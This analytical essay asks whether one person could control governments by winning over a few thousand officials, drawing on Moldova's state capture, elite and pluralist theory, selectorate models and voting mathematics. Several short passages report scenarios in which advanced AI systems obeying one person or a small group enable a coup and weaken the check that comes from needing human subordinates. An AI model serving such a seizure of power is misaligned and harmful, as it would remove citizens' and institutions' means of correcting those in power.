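# Could One Person Control Governments by Influencing a Few Thousand People?

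## What it would mean for one person to control a government

Governments act through people in office. Ministers sign orders, legislators vote, judges rule and generals command troops, and in any one country these people are a tiny share of the population. This leads to the claim that one influential person who won over the right few thousand of them could gain majority control of government, meaning control of enough votes or posts to determine its decisions. Versions of the claim appear in political science that counts the supporters a leader needs, in studies of state capture (when private or hidden interests direct public institutions through the people who run them), and in recent work on how advanced AI could help a small group seize power.

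The claim could mean that one person controls a majority inside a single government, or that one person controls most of the world's governments. The second would require controlling at least 97 of the United Nations' 193 member states at the same time. But the number of governments someone controls is a poor measure of power. The 97 least populous members have a small share of the world's people, so someone could control all of them and still be less powerful than the president of one large country.

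Writers on world-level power often mean something stronger than control of several states. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), uses the word "singleton" for a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) says that, in the extreme, almost all global power could end up with one country, one company or one person. Carnegie Endowment (2008) described something weaker, a globalised elite whose influence crosses borders. Its example was the financial crisis of that time, when regulators relied on being able to get the heads of the biggest financial firms into a room or onto a conference call. Those firms had influence in many countries at once, but no one person at any of them controlled a government through it.

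### Influence and control

Influence means changing what someone would otherwise have decided. Control means reliably getting one's way across many decisions, even against opposition.

A person who can change some of a government's decisions has influence over it, but not control. Suppose a donor gives to the campaigns of a dozen legislators and gets a clause in a tax bill that exempts her industry from a levy. If the legislators would have left the clause out without her, she had influence, and it may be worth a fortune to her. The same legislature can still raise the minimum wage over her objections a month later. A donor with control would win every contested vote, including those on the tax clause, the budget, the choice of judges and whether to investigate his own companies, even when unions, newspapers and other rich donors all opposed him.

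The word "contested" matters in that example. A donor whose side wins 95 votes out of 100 may have changed none of them, if the legislators agreed with him to begin with. (The political scientist Robert Dahl made wins over real opposition his test for whether a ruling elite exists at all.)

A computer science model gives a rough idea of why control costs so much more than influence over a single clause. In *The Complexity of Probabilistic Lobbying* (2009), each politician has some probability of voting the lobby's way on each issue, and money raises that probability. The lobby can buy a whole politician, in which case the payment is spread evenly over all the issues on the docket. A payment of $300 therefore puts $100 behind each of three issues, but only $10 behind each of thirty, while a donor who wants a single clause can spend the whole sum on it. The model has only one lobby, whereas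 a real donor seeking control must also beat rivals who pay.

### Holding a post and directing the person who holds it

People can gain influence over a government in several ways. They can hold office or decide who gets and keeps it. They can pay with bribes, campaign money or public funds. They can use persuasion to change what an official believes or wants. They can threaten an official with prosecution, exposure or violence. And they can control what information reaches officials or their voters.

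In Moldova, between Romania and Ukraine, observers saw one man use most of these routes together. Vladimir Plahotniuc, a businessman, led the country's Democratic Party. *Moldova’s Regime Change*, a 2019 analysis in Eurasia Daily Monitor, reports that his party won 19 of the 101 seats in parliament in 2014 and a year later had drawn members of other parties into a bloc of almost 60. His appointees headed the ministries, the general prosecutor's office, the intelligence service and the main state companies, and five of the six Constitutional Court justices were members or nominees of his party. The party held 32 percent of mayoralties after the 2015 local elections and an estimated 75 percent three years later, because membership made a town eligible for government money. He also owned four television channels with national reach. The analysis describes compromising material on other people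 as the basis of the whole system. Associated Press' *A Moldovan oligarch and ex-opposition leader gets a 19-year sentence* (2026) reports a related American allegation, that he controlled law enforcement and used it against political and business rivals. Public persuasion seems to have contributed least, since he remained deeply unpopular throughout.

Plahotniuc denies any wrongdoing. In April 2026 a court convicted him of bank fraud, organising a criminal group and money laundering over the disappearance of about $1 billion from Moldovan banks in 2014, according to RFE/RL's *Moldovan Oligarch Vladimir Plahotniuc Sentenced To 19 Years In Prison*. Both sides have appealed, as Popa (2026) reports in *Apărarea lui Plahotniuc cere rejudecarea de la zero a dosarului „Frauda bancară”*. None of those convictions is for capturing the state, so that claim needs some caution because it rests on analysts,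 journalists and foreign governments.

Observers also disagreed about whether one person was in charge. The European Parliament, in a 2018 text quoted by European Interest, described power "in the hands of a small group of people". *Moldova's Regime Change* argues that one man ruled, and so rejects the label "oligarchy", which implies a group. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a leader commands an inner circle or has to bargain with it, at least until the leader and the circle disagree.

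Plahotniuc never became prime minister. In January 2016 President Nicolae Timofti refused to nominate him, citing doubts about his integrity, and Pavel Filip of the same party took the post. According to Eurasia Daily Monitor, this made little difference because the government answered to Plahotniuc anyway. Unlike a prime minister, someone who directs one from behind the scenes needs no nomination or confirmation vote and can leave the blame with someone else. But that person can't sign legally binding orders, so each instruction works only if somebody else carries it out.

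Plahotniuc lost control of Moldova's government in June 2019, when President Igor Dodon's Socialists, who had worked with him, joined the pro-Western ACUM bloc in a new majority of 61 seats. His Democratic Party gave up power on 14 June, as DW's *Moldovan oligarch's party steps down* (2019) reported, and he left the country the same day. According to the Eurasia Daily Monitor, this happened because Russia pushed the Socialists to switch sides and the European Union and the United States stopped supporting him. If that is right, his control had always depended on foreign governments that he did not direct.

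### Counting the people who matter

After Moldova's election of July 2009, someone could have changed which side held the majority in parliament by winning over three members. The Communists had 48 of the 101 seats and an alliance of four other parties had 53. If three alliance members had switched to the Communists, the Communists would have had a majority of 51 to 50.

A pivotal person is someone whose switch changes the outcome, given how everyone else acts. At 48 to 53 nobody fits that description, because the alliance can lose any one member and still govern. The position changes as members move:

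| Members who have switched | Communists | Alliance | Who is pivotal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 | 53 | nobody |
| 1 | 49 | 52 | nobody |
| 2 | 50 | 51 | each of the 51 alliance members |
| 3 | 51 | 50 | each of the 51 on the Communist side |

Any three of the 53 would do, which makes 23,426 possible trios, so a person looking for three converts can pass over everyone who is hard to convince. But any one of the 51 members of the resulting majority can end it. For example, in 2020, IPN's *One more MP leaves Democratic group* reported that a deputy, Efrosinia Grețu, had left the Democratic group for a new one, and that the governing coalition was down to 50 of 101 seats.

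The number shrinks further if parties vote as blocs. The smallest party in the 2009 alliance had seven seats, and its departure would have cut the alliance to 46. Each of the four party leaders was therefore pivotal if their members followed them.

*Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) defines two more terms. The selectorate is everyone with an institutional say in choosing a leader, and the winning coalition is the smallest set of supporters the leader needs to stay in power. When the 101 deputies choose a prime minister, the selectorate is 101 and the winning coalition is 51. To replace a leader, a challenger has to pull the leader's support below the winning number and assemble a winning coalition of his own. Three deputies who leave the alliance to join the Communists accomplish both, but if they sit as independents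 instead, they accomplish only the first and nobody has a majority.

The selectorate and the winning coalition can both be very small. *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) recounts that only 197 barons and the pope had a say in choosing the successor to Richard I of England in 1199. In a typical autocracy, according to the university lecture slides *Institutions, Incentives, and Power*, party members are the selectorate and the central committee is the winning coalition. In a junta, the officers are the selectorate and some critical group of generals and colonels is the winning coalition.

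What it takes to satisfy a coalition depends on its size. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues imagine a leader with $1,000, which could pay for a public good worth $20 to every citizen. If the leader needs ten supporters, she can give each of them $100, and they will prefer the cash. If she needs a hundred, she can give each only $10, and they will prefer the public good. A real state has far more to hand out, so the example doesn't establish an actual cutoff, but it suggests that private favours work best on small groups.

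The count also depends on whether it includes voters. Voters elect the deputies, so the selectorate in a democracy is, strictly, the whole electorate, but the claim about a few thousand people counts only office-holders. Leaving out ordinary voters is sometimes more reasonable than it looks. In many Indian constituencies, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues write, a local patron can deliver a bloc of votes, so leaders have to satisfy a relatively small group of patrons rather than millions of voters. Elsewhere the theory's terms are hard to apply. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, a critique of the theory, questions their use in authoritarian systems where formal rules for changing leaders are absent or do not matter. Plahotniuc's Moldova had such rules and followed them on paper, yet an observer could have learned little about who ran the government from a list of the people with a legal say in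 choosing the prime minister.

### Four questions in dispute

People who accept all of these definitions can still disagree about the claim, and they part ways on four questions.

In Moldova, the number of votes a party needed would not have predicted whether it could win them. In the spring of 2009, the Communists held 60 seats and needed 61 votes to elect a president, so one opposition deputy would have been enough. The opposition boycotted the vote, the Communists never got the extra vote, and they fell to 48 seats in the repeat election. In the winter of 2015–16, the Democratic Party grew from 19 seats to 57 within weeks by taking in deputies from other parties, according to Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Sales and Purchases in Moldova’s Parliamentary Marketplace*.

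Many of the deputies who changed sides in 2015–16 returned to parliament in 2019 as Democrats and, according to the same Eurasia Daily Monitor analysis, changed sides again in 2020. Someone who switches for one reward can switch again for another, so keeping their loyalty takes continued rewards.

How hard it would be for one person to take control may depend on how concentrated influence already is. Elite theory holds that a small group in top institutional posts makes a society's main decisions. Pluralism holds that power is spread among competing groups, none of which wins consistently. If elite theory is right, going from control by a small group to control by one person may be a short step, but the group may not be united. The Carnegie Endowment article that described a global elite added that it was not monolithic. If pluralism is right, anyone who tries to take control has to beat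 a different set of opponents on each issue.

If AI systems did the work of officials and soldiers and obeyed one person, fewer humans would be pivotal, and it would matter less whether those people could be won over or would stay loyal. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) contrasts traditional coups, which need many human conspirators, with a coup that a small group could carry out using highly advanced AI. In its example, a company executive, with a few trusted researchers, gets unrestricted access to the firm's next system. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar go further in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, where a single person has millions of superintelligent systems helping to seize power. No coup of this kind has yet tested these scenarios. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that concentrated power does not by itself establish catastrophe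 or permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts either has to explain why the available means of correction would fail. In Moldova, the means of correction was a rival majority of 61 deputies, which took about three and a half years to form.

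## The argument that a few thousand people would be enough

Fifty-one votes were enough to install or remove a government in Moldova's parliament. The argument that a few thousand people would be enough applies the same kind of count to larger countries and then to the world. It relies partly on adding up votes and partly on the work of sociologists and political scientists who have tried to identify the people at the top of a society, including many who hold no public office. These scholars wanted to show that a small group has most of the power. They did not argue that one person could direct the group, which is a claim added by the people who make the wider argument.

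### Mills and the command posts

The sociologist C. Wright Mills (1956), in *The Power Elite*, argued that the heads of the largest corporations, the top officials of the executive branch and the senior military commanders made the main national decisions in the United States. Each held what he called a command post, a position at the head of a large organisation. He placed Congress and most lobbying lower, at the "middle levels of power". He accepted that groups bargained and balanced one another there, as pluralists believe, but he thought they were bargaining over less important issues.

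In the 1930s, by his account, business, farmers and organised labour fought over the federal government, and none of them could use it for its own ends for long. The elite he described formed only during the Second World War, when corporate executives took charge of the war economy. It lasted because the prospect of another war kept the armed forces and their suppliers at the centre of policy.

Mills thought the three circles could act together partly because their interests overlapped and partly because people kept moving between them. An executive whose company made weapons might become secretary of defense, and a wartime general might join a corporate board. These people formed the elite's inner core, along with the corporate lawyers and investment bankers who arranged business between the circles. Members of the elite also had a similar outlook. Many came from well-off Protestant families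 and had gone to Ivy League colleges, but Mills gave more weight to how people won promotion. If the leaders of every large organisation admire and promote the same qualities, the people who rise will resemble each other even when their backgrounds differ. He admitted that the elite had factions and clashing ambitions, but thought common interests and internal discipline outweighed them.

Mills wrote that each member of the group takes the others seriously into account, even those who have no direct part in a decision. By winning over the most respected members, someone who hoped to control a government might therefore change what the rest did without approaching them.

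But the common outlook would also make the elite harder to influence. Mills thought its members could not rise above the codes they had learned in their careers, at least in the years most of them had left. His example was Charles Erwin Wilson, who went from running General Motors to running the Defense Department. Such a man could sell his shares, but his friends, training and interests still tied him to the corporate world. If Mills is right, a person could easily get the elite to agree to what it already wants, but this would change very little, and any other goal would require changing outlooks that rarely change.

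C. Wright Mills showed that the corporate rich had a disproportionate share of wealth and of top executive posts, and he assumed that people in those positions had power. G. William Domhoff (2007), a critic of pluralism, concedes in *C. Wright Mills, Power Structure Research, and the Failures of Mainstream Political Science* that Mills studied no decisions. Robert Dahl objected that Mills had never tested his idea on a set of specific cases. Domhoff answers that corporate leaders have filled cabinets for decades, and that somebody behind the scenes is unlikely to have made all their decisions for them.

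That is a reasonable reply to the suggestion that they were figureheads, but it doesn't show that they agreed with one another. There is little evidence on how much officials agree. Benjamin Rohr (2025), in *Elite cohesion in the American administrative state, 1898–1998*, points out that researchers have concentrated on corporate leaders, especially the boards they share, and have seldom studied cohesion at the top of the state.

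Elite theorists also argue that a few early decisions settle many later ones. H. T. Reynolds's *The Power Elite*, an undated course text with the same title as the 1956 book, compares public policy to a tree. The trunk was American leaders' decision in 1947 to adopt containment, the policy of resisting Soviet expansion. A branch was their later decision to keep nuclear weapons on land-based missiles, submarines and bombers. Congress argued about a twig, whether to build the B-1 bomber. On this view, a person who influenced the handful of officials behind containment would have shaped four decades of votes without winning over the legislators who cast them.

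The same history suggests that a decision at the top was not enough. According to Reynolds, the officials brought in selected senators to secure their support, and the Truman administration ran a large public relations campaign to win over voters.

### How long the list is

Since 1972, the political scientist Thomas Dye and his students have listed the top posts in American government, business, media, law, education and charitable foundations. Reynolds reports their finding that fewer than 250 people hold the most influential posts in all three branches of the federal government, and that about 200 run the three major television networks and most of the national newspaper chains. The people on the full list head organisations with half of the country's industrial, communications, transport and banking assets and two-thirds of its insurance assets. They don't own those assets, and they lose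 their say over them when they leave the post. In a later edition of *Who's Running America?*, Dye (2014) still held that power stays with large institutions whoever is in the White House.

*The Distribution of Wealth and Income*, a set of undated course notes from Pitzer College, puts Dye's total at seven to eight thousand people. For the presidency of George W. Bush, researchers counted 7,314 top positions but only 5,778 people in them, because some people held more than one. The course notes also give a figure of four to five thousand from Kenneth Prewitt and Sidney Verba. Prewitt and Verba were closer to the pluralists and Dye was closer to the elite theorists, yet Dye's figure was higher. The number of leaders therefore does not settle which side is right, since a pluralist can agree that only a few thousand people lead the country and still deny that they act together.

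The length of the list also depends on how far down the researcher goes and over how many years. *OPERA Data Bank* describes William Genieys's research programme, which covered more than 3,000 people in top American positions in just two areas, defence and social welfare, between 1988 and 2010. Rohr found 2,221 people in a century of top administrative appointments. The figure of 250 covers the key posts at one moment. Anyone who wanted to direct policy for twenty years would also have to win over each new holder, which would bring the number of people closer to those in the longer lists.

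The usual number for the whole world is 6,000. David Rothkopf introduced the idea of a globalised elite in *They're Global Citizens. They're Hugely Rich. And They Pull the Strings* (2008), which described a "superclass" of roughly 6,000 people who can regularly influence millions of lives across borders. About 60 percent of them came from the two sides of the Atlantic.

Dye's total for the United States alone is larger than Rothkopf's for the whole world because Dye counted posts at the top of American institutions, most of which have little influence abroad, while Rothkopf required a level of influence that most holders of those posts lack. If he had required influence over tens of millions of lives, his list would have been shorter still. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the two totals as separate measurements that agree on "a few thousand".

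The 6,000 would also be of little use to someone trying to assemble a majority. The superclass includes heads of state and generals, but also bankers, media owners, religious leaders, a few artists and scientists, and the heads of terrorist and criminal organisations. Most of them have no vote in any cabinet or parliament, though they can influence the people who do. Rothkopf claims that Exxon and a handful of other oil companies lobbied the White House into opting out of the Kyoto accords on climate change, which is influence over one important decision by one government. He rejects the idea of a conspiracy because the members are too diverse and self-interested, but adds that they are hard to resist when their interests align. He also expected that the next American president would still be the most powerful person in the world.

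### A formal count for the United States

Counting only the officials whose votes the Constitution requires gives a much smaller number. To pass a contested federal law and have it survive a court challenge, a person needs the president and, if everyone votes, 218 of the 435 representatives, 51 of the 100 senators and five of the nine Supreme Court justices. That is 275 people in a country of about 340 million.

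| Aim | House | Senate | President | Justices | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a law with the president's signature and have the Court uphold it | 218 | 51 | 1 | 5 | 275 |
| The same, when opponents in the Senate use its rules to prolong debate | 218 | 60 | 1 | 5 | 284 |
| Pass a law over the president's veto and have the Court uphold it | 290 | 67 | 0 | 5 | 362 |
| Stop any new law | 0 | 34 | 1 | 0 | 35 |

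Stopping laws takes far fewer people than passing them. The president can veto any bill, and Congress needs two-thirds of each house to override him, so 34 loyal senators are enough to sustain every veto. But those 35 people could not pass a budget or create an agency, so they would have a great deal of influence and still fall well short of control.

On a single issue, 275 can be too high, because many of the 218 representatives may already support a bill, and a buyer needs to pay only for the votes he lacks. Legislators do sometimes switch for money, as opposition members did in Peru in 2000.

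Controlling a government would take more than 275 people. The same people would have to vote together on every contested vote, even when their own voters disagreed with them. The whole House and about a third of the Senate are up for election every two years. Officials would also have to carry out the laws. The president elected in 2008 had between 3,500 and 4,000 positions to fill, 1,141 of which required Senate confirmation, and career civil servants far outnumber these appointees. The 50 states have their own legislatures, courts and police, and 38 of them must agree to any amendment to the Constitution.

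This count also fits badly with elite theory. Of the 275 people, 269 are members of Congress, whom Mills placed at the middle levels of power. The count leaves out generals and company directors, who make up a large part of his elite, because they have no vote on the laws. If Mills was right about who matters, most of the people counted are the wrong ones. Someone arguing for the claim can use either approach, but can't treat one as confirming the other.

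### A count for the world

The simplest way to get "a few thousand" from the structure of governments is to count senior ministers. A majority of the United Nations is 97 governments. If each has 25 senior ministers, and someone needs to influence all of them, the total is 2,425 people.

The result depends almost entirely on what each government is supposed to require:

| People needed in each government | Total for 97 governments |
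|---|---|
| The head of government only | 97 |
| A majority of a 25-member cabinet | 1,261 |
| The whole cabinet | 2,425 |
| As many as in the American count | 26,675 |

The lowest figure would be about right if every head of government could command the rest of the state, as some can. The highest is too high for most countries, since few have legislatures as large as the American one, but it is closer to the number needed to control a state with a working parliament and courts. "A few thousand" therefore depends on ministers being enough. In many countries they are not, because a parliament can vote them out, a court can annul their orders or an army can refuse to obey. In others, such as Moldova under Plahotniuc, ministers barely matter.

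The ministers also keep changing. If a government lasts four years on average, about 24 of the 97 will leave office each year, along with some 600 ministers. The person at the centre would have to win over their successors at the same rate just to keep the total at 97.

### Majorities inside majorities

A group well short of an overall majority can still decide a vote held in stages if it has majorities in enough of the smaller groups. Suppose nine people are split into three groups of three. Each group votes, and its choice counts as one vote in the final round. Winning requires two groups, and winning each group requires two people, so four of the nine can prevail over the other five.

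Each further level makes the winning share smaller. With ten levels, the bottom contains 3¹⁰, or 59,049, people. To win at the top, a faction needs two out of three groups at every level and two people in each of the bottom groups that count. That makes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, people, so the faction can win with 1.7 percent of the total even if everyone else is opposed.

The result requires perfect placement. If the same 1,024 people were scattered at random, they would on average have a majority in only about 18 of the 19,683 bottom groups, and would almost certainly win nothing at the next level up. Extra levels help a minority that can choose where its members sit, but with random placement they reduce even a large faction's chances. If a third of the people belong to the faction and everyone else votes against it, its chance of winning is 26 percent in a single group of three, 17 percent with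 two levels, 7 percent with three and less than a tenth of a percent with five.

Real institutions contain some nesting. If the majority parties in Congress held exactly 218 House seats and 51 Senate seats, and all their members voted as their own party meeting had decided, then 110 representatives and 26 senators could decide what each house did. The formal count would drop from 275 to 142. American parties rarely bind their members this tightly, but parties in other countries sometimes do.

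However, nesting alone would not let a few thousand people control the whole world's population. Twelve levels of groups of three cover about 530,000 people, and a perfectly placed faction needs 4,096 of them. Covering more than eight billion people takes 21 levels, and the faction then needs about 2.1 million. The claimed number is in the thousands only because officials are already at the top of the structure and everyone below has handed decisions to them.

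### A united bloc among people who vote at random

Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist, calculated in 1946 how much influence a small group can gain just by voting together. The group's members can be any voters, as long as everyone else votes independently, as if each tossed a coin.

Suppose a bloc of B people always votes yes, and n other people each vote yes or no with equal probability. Count each yes as +1 and each no as −1. The average of a single coin-toss vote is then 0 and its variance, the usual measure of spread, is 1. Variances add when votes are independent, so the total of n votes has a variance of n and a standard deviation of √n. When n is large, the total follows a bell curve around zero. The bloc adds B to it, so yes wins whenever the others' total is above −B. That point lies B/√n standard deviations below the middle of the curve, and the chance of landing above it is

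Φ(B/√n),

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations above its middle.

With a million other voters, √n is 1,000. A bloc of 1,000 wins with probability Φ(1), or about 84 percent, and a bloc of 2,000 wins with probability Φ(2), or about 98 percent. Such small blocs usually win because a million coin tosses nearly cancel out, typically leaving a margin of about 1,000 votes either way. The bloc needs to grow only with the square root of the electorate, so with a hundred million other voters, a bloc of 10,000 would still win 84 percent of the time.

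The bloc of 1,000 wins 84 percent of votes but changes the result in only 34 percent of them, because its side would win half the time by chance even if the bloc stayed at home.

The bigger difficulty is that real people do not vote independently. They belong to the same parties, follow the same news and live through the same recessions, so their votes tend to move together. If the share of other voters who favour yes varies around 50 percent from one vote to the next, with a standard deviation of one percentage point, then a one-point swing in a million votes changes the margin by 20,000, far more than a bloc of 1,000 could.

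| Size of bloc, with a million other voters | Wins if the others vote independently | Wins if they swing together by 1 point | Wins if they swing together by 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 84% | 52% | 50% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 54% | 51% |
| 20,000 | nearly 100% | 84% | 58% |
| 100,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 84% |

Very little correlation between voters is enough to do this. With a swing of one point, two voters picked at random agree 50.02 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if they voted by coin toss. No one could detect that difference by watching a pair of voters, yet the bloc has to be about twenty times larger to win as often as before. Once a common swing dominates, the bloc also has to grow in proportion to the electorate rather than to its square root.

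A steady lean among the other voters is worse for the bloc. If they vote independently but each is 51 percent likely to vote no, the majority against the bloc averages 20,000 and varies by only about 1,000 from vote to vote. A bloc of 1,000 would essentially never win. Penrose's formula therefore applies best to questions on which the public has no common opinion at all, and someone seeking control would rarely find that the questions they had to win were of that kind.

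Inside a legislature, members of a party often vote together, so their votes are much more strongly correlated than in any of these examples. This can help a small group, but only when the parties are nearly equal in size. Three deputies could have reversed Moldova's majority in 2009, but they could not have done so if the majority had been 70 to 31.

The number of formally decisive people is therefore small, at 275 for an American law, or about 2,400 if the ministers of 97 governments are enough. But these calculations all assume that these people already vote the way one person wants, and don't address whether anyone could get them to do so.

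## The argument that winning over those people would not give control

Some critics of the wider claim doubt that the 275 Americans whose votes can pass a law and have it upheld would stay together for long, even if one person won them over. Others accept that they might, but point out that far more people would still have to go along with their decisions.

### Dahl's test of a ruling elite

In 1958 Robert Dahl, a critic of Mills, set out how to properly test the claim that an elite rules. Whoever makes the claim must first say exactly who belongs to the elite, then find a fair sample of important decisions on which the elite disagreed with other groups. The claim holds only if the elite regularly got its way in those decisions.

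Dahl insisted on a defined group because he saw that a believer could otherwise easily rescue the theory. If a town's visible leaders keep losing, the believer can say that hidden leaders stand behind them, and if the hidden leaders lose too, that there may be others behind those. A claim about one named person avoids this problem but is still hard to test. Someone who works behind the scenes rarely puts their wishes on record before a vote, so when a bill passes, an observer can't easily tell whether that person wanted it beforehand.

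Dahl also distinguished a group's potential for control from its potential for unity. A group has a high potential for control if it would almost certainly get its way whenever its members all agreed and acted together. The soldiers of most countries could overthrow the government if they acted together, but in most years they have not agreed to do so. A smaller group whose members agree may achieve more. The count of 275 Americans measures only potential for control.

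A few extra followers can make up for occasional, unrelated defections. Suppose someone has exactly 218 followers in the House, every other member opposes her, and each follower votes as instructed 99 times out of 100, independently of the others. All 218 will vote as instructed only about 11 percent of the time. With 225 followers, seven can defect without changing the result, and the group will win more than 99 percent of the time. Extra followers help much less when people defect for the same reason. If a newspaper reveals that all 225 took money from one donor, dozens may abandon her on the same day.

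Dahl also warned that people who influence one subject may not influence another. He studied decisions about urban redevelopment, public schools and party nominations in New Haven, Connecticut, and concluded in 1961 that different people had the most influence over each. Pluralists explain such results by pointing out that influence has many sources. *Neo-Pluralism* (Manley, 1983), a critique of their work, describes their claim that no single asset, such as money, gives anyone excessive power. A rich donor might get her way on redevelopment but fail to persuade a school board that cares more about teachers and parents.

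Studies of other cities reached different conclusions. Domhoff's *Power Structure Research and the Hope for Democracy* reports that later studies of Atlanta, some using Dahl's own method of tracing decisions, supported the sociologist Floyd Hunter's finding that a few corporate leaders held power there. Pluralists answered that southern cities were unusual. *A Critique of the Pluralist Model* (1969) argues that even Dahl's findings on New Haven were in some ways close to those of the elite theorists, and that he and Hunter differed partly in how they interpreted their data. But neither man claimed that one person ran the city he studied.

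### Decisions that never reach a vote

Elite theorists reply that Dahl's test covers only open disputes. In 1962 the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that people also use power to keep awkward issues from coming up, which they called its second face. Matthew Crenson gave an example in his 1971 study of air pollution in two neighbouring Indiana steel towns. East Chicago adopted controls in 1949. Gary, where U.S. Steel dominated the economy, waited until 1962, although the company had done little openly to oppose them. Anyone who applied Dahl's test to Gary in the early 1950s would have found no contested decision, and so no win to credit to the company.

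In *Power*, Steven Lukes adds a third dimension, in which people come to want what suits the powerful and so have no grievance to raise. He thinks researchers should study the aspects of power that are hardest to observe.

This reply supports the claim that influencing a few thousand people could be enough, because someone who controls the agenda needs fewer votes. If the official who schedules a parliament's business keeps an inquiry off the calendar, nobody has to find a majority to defeat it. But control of the agenda, like a veto, works best for blocking action.

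It is also hard to tell who, if anyone, is responsible when a government does not act. Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, objected that Bachrach and Baratz had not distinguished issues that someone covertly suppresses from issues that a political system's general bias keeps from being raised. A parliament might never debate an inheritance tax because a donor paid the speaker to block it, which would be evidence of the donor's power, or because no deputy ever thought of proposing one.

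### What it costs to keep supporters

Selectorate theory, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' account of how leaders stay in power, gives a reason why supporters might stay with their current leader. In a simplified version covering a single period, let R be the resources a leader can spend, W the size of the winning coalition she needs and S the size of the selectorate.

A challenger offers to replace her and to share all of R among a winning coalition of his own. He will need only W people out of S, so a supporter who helps him into office can't be sure of a place. If everyone in the selectorate has an equal chance, the supporter gets a place with probability W/S, and a place is worth R/W. The expected value of deserting is therefore

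(W/S) × (R/W) = R/S.

The leader must pay each supporter at least that much, so the whole coalition costs her at least RW/S. With R = 100:

| Winning coalition (W) | Selectorate (S) | Chance of a place under the challenger | Least she must pay each supporter | Least she must pay in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1% | 0.1 | 1 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 50% | 0.1 | 50 |
| 10 | 20 | 50% | 5 | 50 |

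The leader in the first row can keep 99 of her 100 units. The leader in the last row needs the same number of supporters but has to pay each of them fifty times as much, because they have a 50% chance of a place under the next leader.

An outsider would struggle to outbid the first leader. Suppose she pays each of her ten supporters 2, which is twenty times the minimum. The challenger promises them 10 each, everything he would have. A supporter who sees only a 1 percent chance of collecting values that promise at 0.1, so he stays with her. The challenger could offer cash in advance instead, but he would have to pay each person more than 1.9 and win over several of them at once. If only one deserts, the leader can replace him from the 990 people outside her coalition, any of whom would be better off inside it. All this assumes that failed plotters go unpunished, whereas real dictators often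 imprison or kill them.

So a state with very few essential supporters may be harder to take over than it seems, if those supporters know how many people could replace them. But in the model, someone could still win over the leader herself. That person would not need to outbid her, and would benefit from her supporters' loyalty for as long as she cooperated.

The model omits a good deal, including the future payments that a supporter would lose by deserting, because it covers only one period. The challenger in the model also cannot make a believable promise, though a real one might have relatives or old comrades in the coalition who trust him to keep them in his coalition. If the ten supporters in the first row had been certain of their places in his coalition, his offer of 10 would have beaten anything less than the leader's entire budget.

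In *Winning Coalition Size and Economic Performance*, Hanson and Gallagher (2012) criticise the full theory for assuming that everyone in the selectorate wants the same things. They compared China, Taiwan, Vietnam and the two Koreas. Mao and Taiwan's leaders both depended on small coalitions, yet Taiwan combined state direction with private business and grew quickly, while Mao's government collectivised farming and nationalised industry. China and Vietnam later changed their economic policies dramatically, and Hanson and Gallagher found no evidence that this was caused by a change in the measured size of either country's coalition or selectorate. In their view, what mattered was who belonged to the coalition and what those people preferred.

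They also argue that the theory gives too little weight to people outside the selectorate. Rulers who fear a revolt may build schools and clinics as well as prisons, depending on what their institutions can deliver.

If they are right, money would buy less control than the formula implies. A general who believes in central planning might accept a payment to keep the leader in office and still obstruct a plan to privatise the factories.

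### The people who carry out the orders

In August 1991 eight Soviet officials tried to take power from President Mikhail Gorbachev. They included the vice-president, the prime minister, the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, the security service. They held most of the posts that would top a list of the country's key people. But large crowds gathered around the Russian parliament building, some army units sided with Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, and the KGB's special forces did not storm the building. The coup collapsed on the third day.

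Those officials needed thousands of subordinates to do something dangerous and plainly irregular. Subordinates can also weaken an ordinary policy without refusing anything. If an order passes through five levels of an organisation and each level carries out 90 percent of what reaches it, only 59 percent of the order is carried out. North Korea's rulers face little open opposition, yet Hanson and Gallagher report that politics has blocked attempts at economic reform, because the officials who would carry out the reform also run the central plan.

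In some states the subordinates are stronger than the politicians. Ruth First, who wrote about coups in Africa, described the bureaucracy, the army and the civil service as a "reserve authority" that took over when politicians could no longer contain their conflicts. She thought many ruling groups were weak after independence because they had no base in the economy. A person who won over the cabinet of such a country might control only the weakest part of its government.

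Courts and regional governments can refuse more openly. In 1997 the US Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not order local sheriffs to run background checks on gun buyers, so a federal law that depends on state and local officers may need their consent. But judges have no troops, so their rulings also depend on officials' willingness to follow them.

The need for obedience is a weaker check on quieter forms of control. When a prosecutor drops a case or a clerk awards a contract to the wrong firm, it looks like routine work, and few people will know enough to object. Plahotniuc's government in Moldova relied on such orders for years. AI systems that did the work of officials and soldiers could weaken the check further.

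### When citizens resist together

Large crowds helped defeat the Soviet plotters. The political scientist Barry Weingast argued in 1997 that rulers respect limits when they expect citizens to resist together, and that citizens often fail to resist together even when it would succeed.

A small example based on his argument shows the difficulty. Two groups of citizens, A and B, have 10 units each. The ruler can stay in power with the support of either group, so resistance succeeds only if both resist. Each group that resists loses 1 unit. The ruler tries to take 4 units from group A.

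| Who resists | A ends up with | B ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6 | 10 |
| Only A | 5 | 10 |
| Only B | 6 | 9 |
| Both | 9 | 9 |

B does better by staying out, whatever A does. A can see this, so it gives up its 4 without a fight. The ruler can make the bargain more secure by sharing some of the 4 with B.

Repetition changes the incentives. If the ruler may target B next year, B has a reason to help A now, provided that A will help B in return. This only works if both groups agree in advance on which acts they will resist. Weingast thought that a constitution could supply that agreement by setting limits that everyone recognises, such as a ban on cancelling elections. Once the ruler believes that both groups will resist, he leaves them alone, so neither has to resist.

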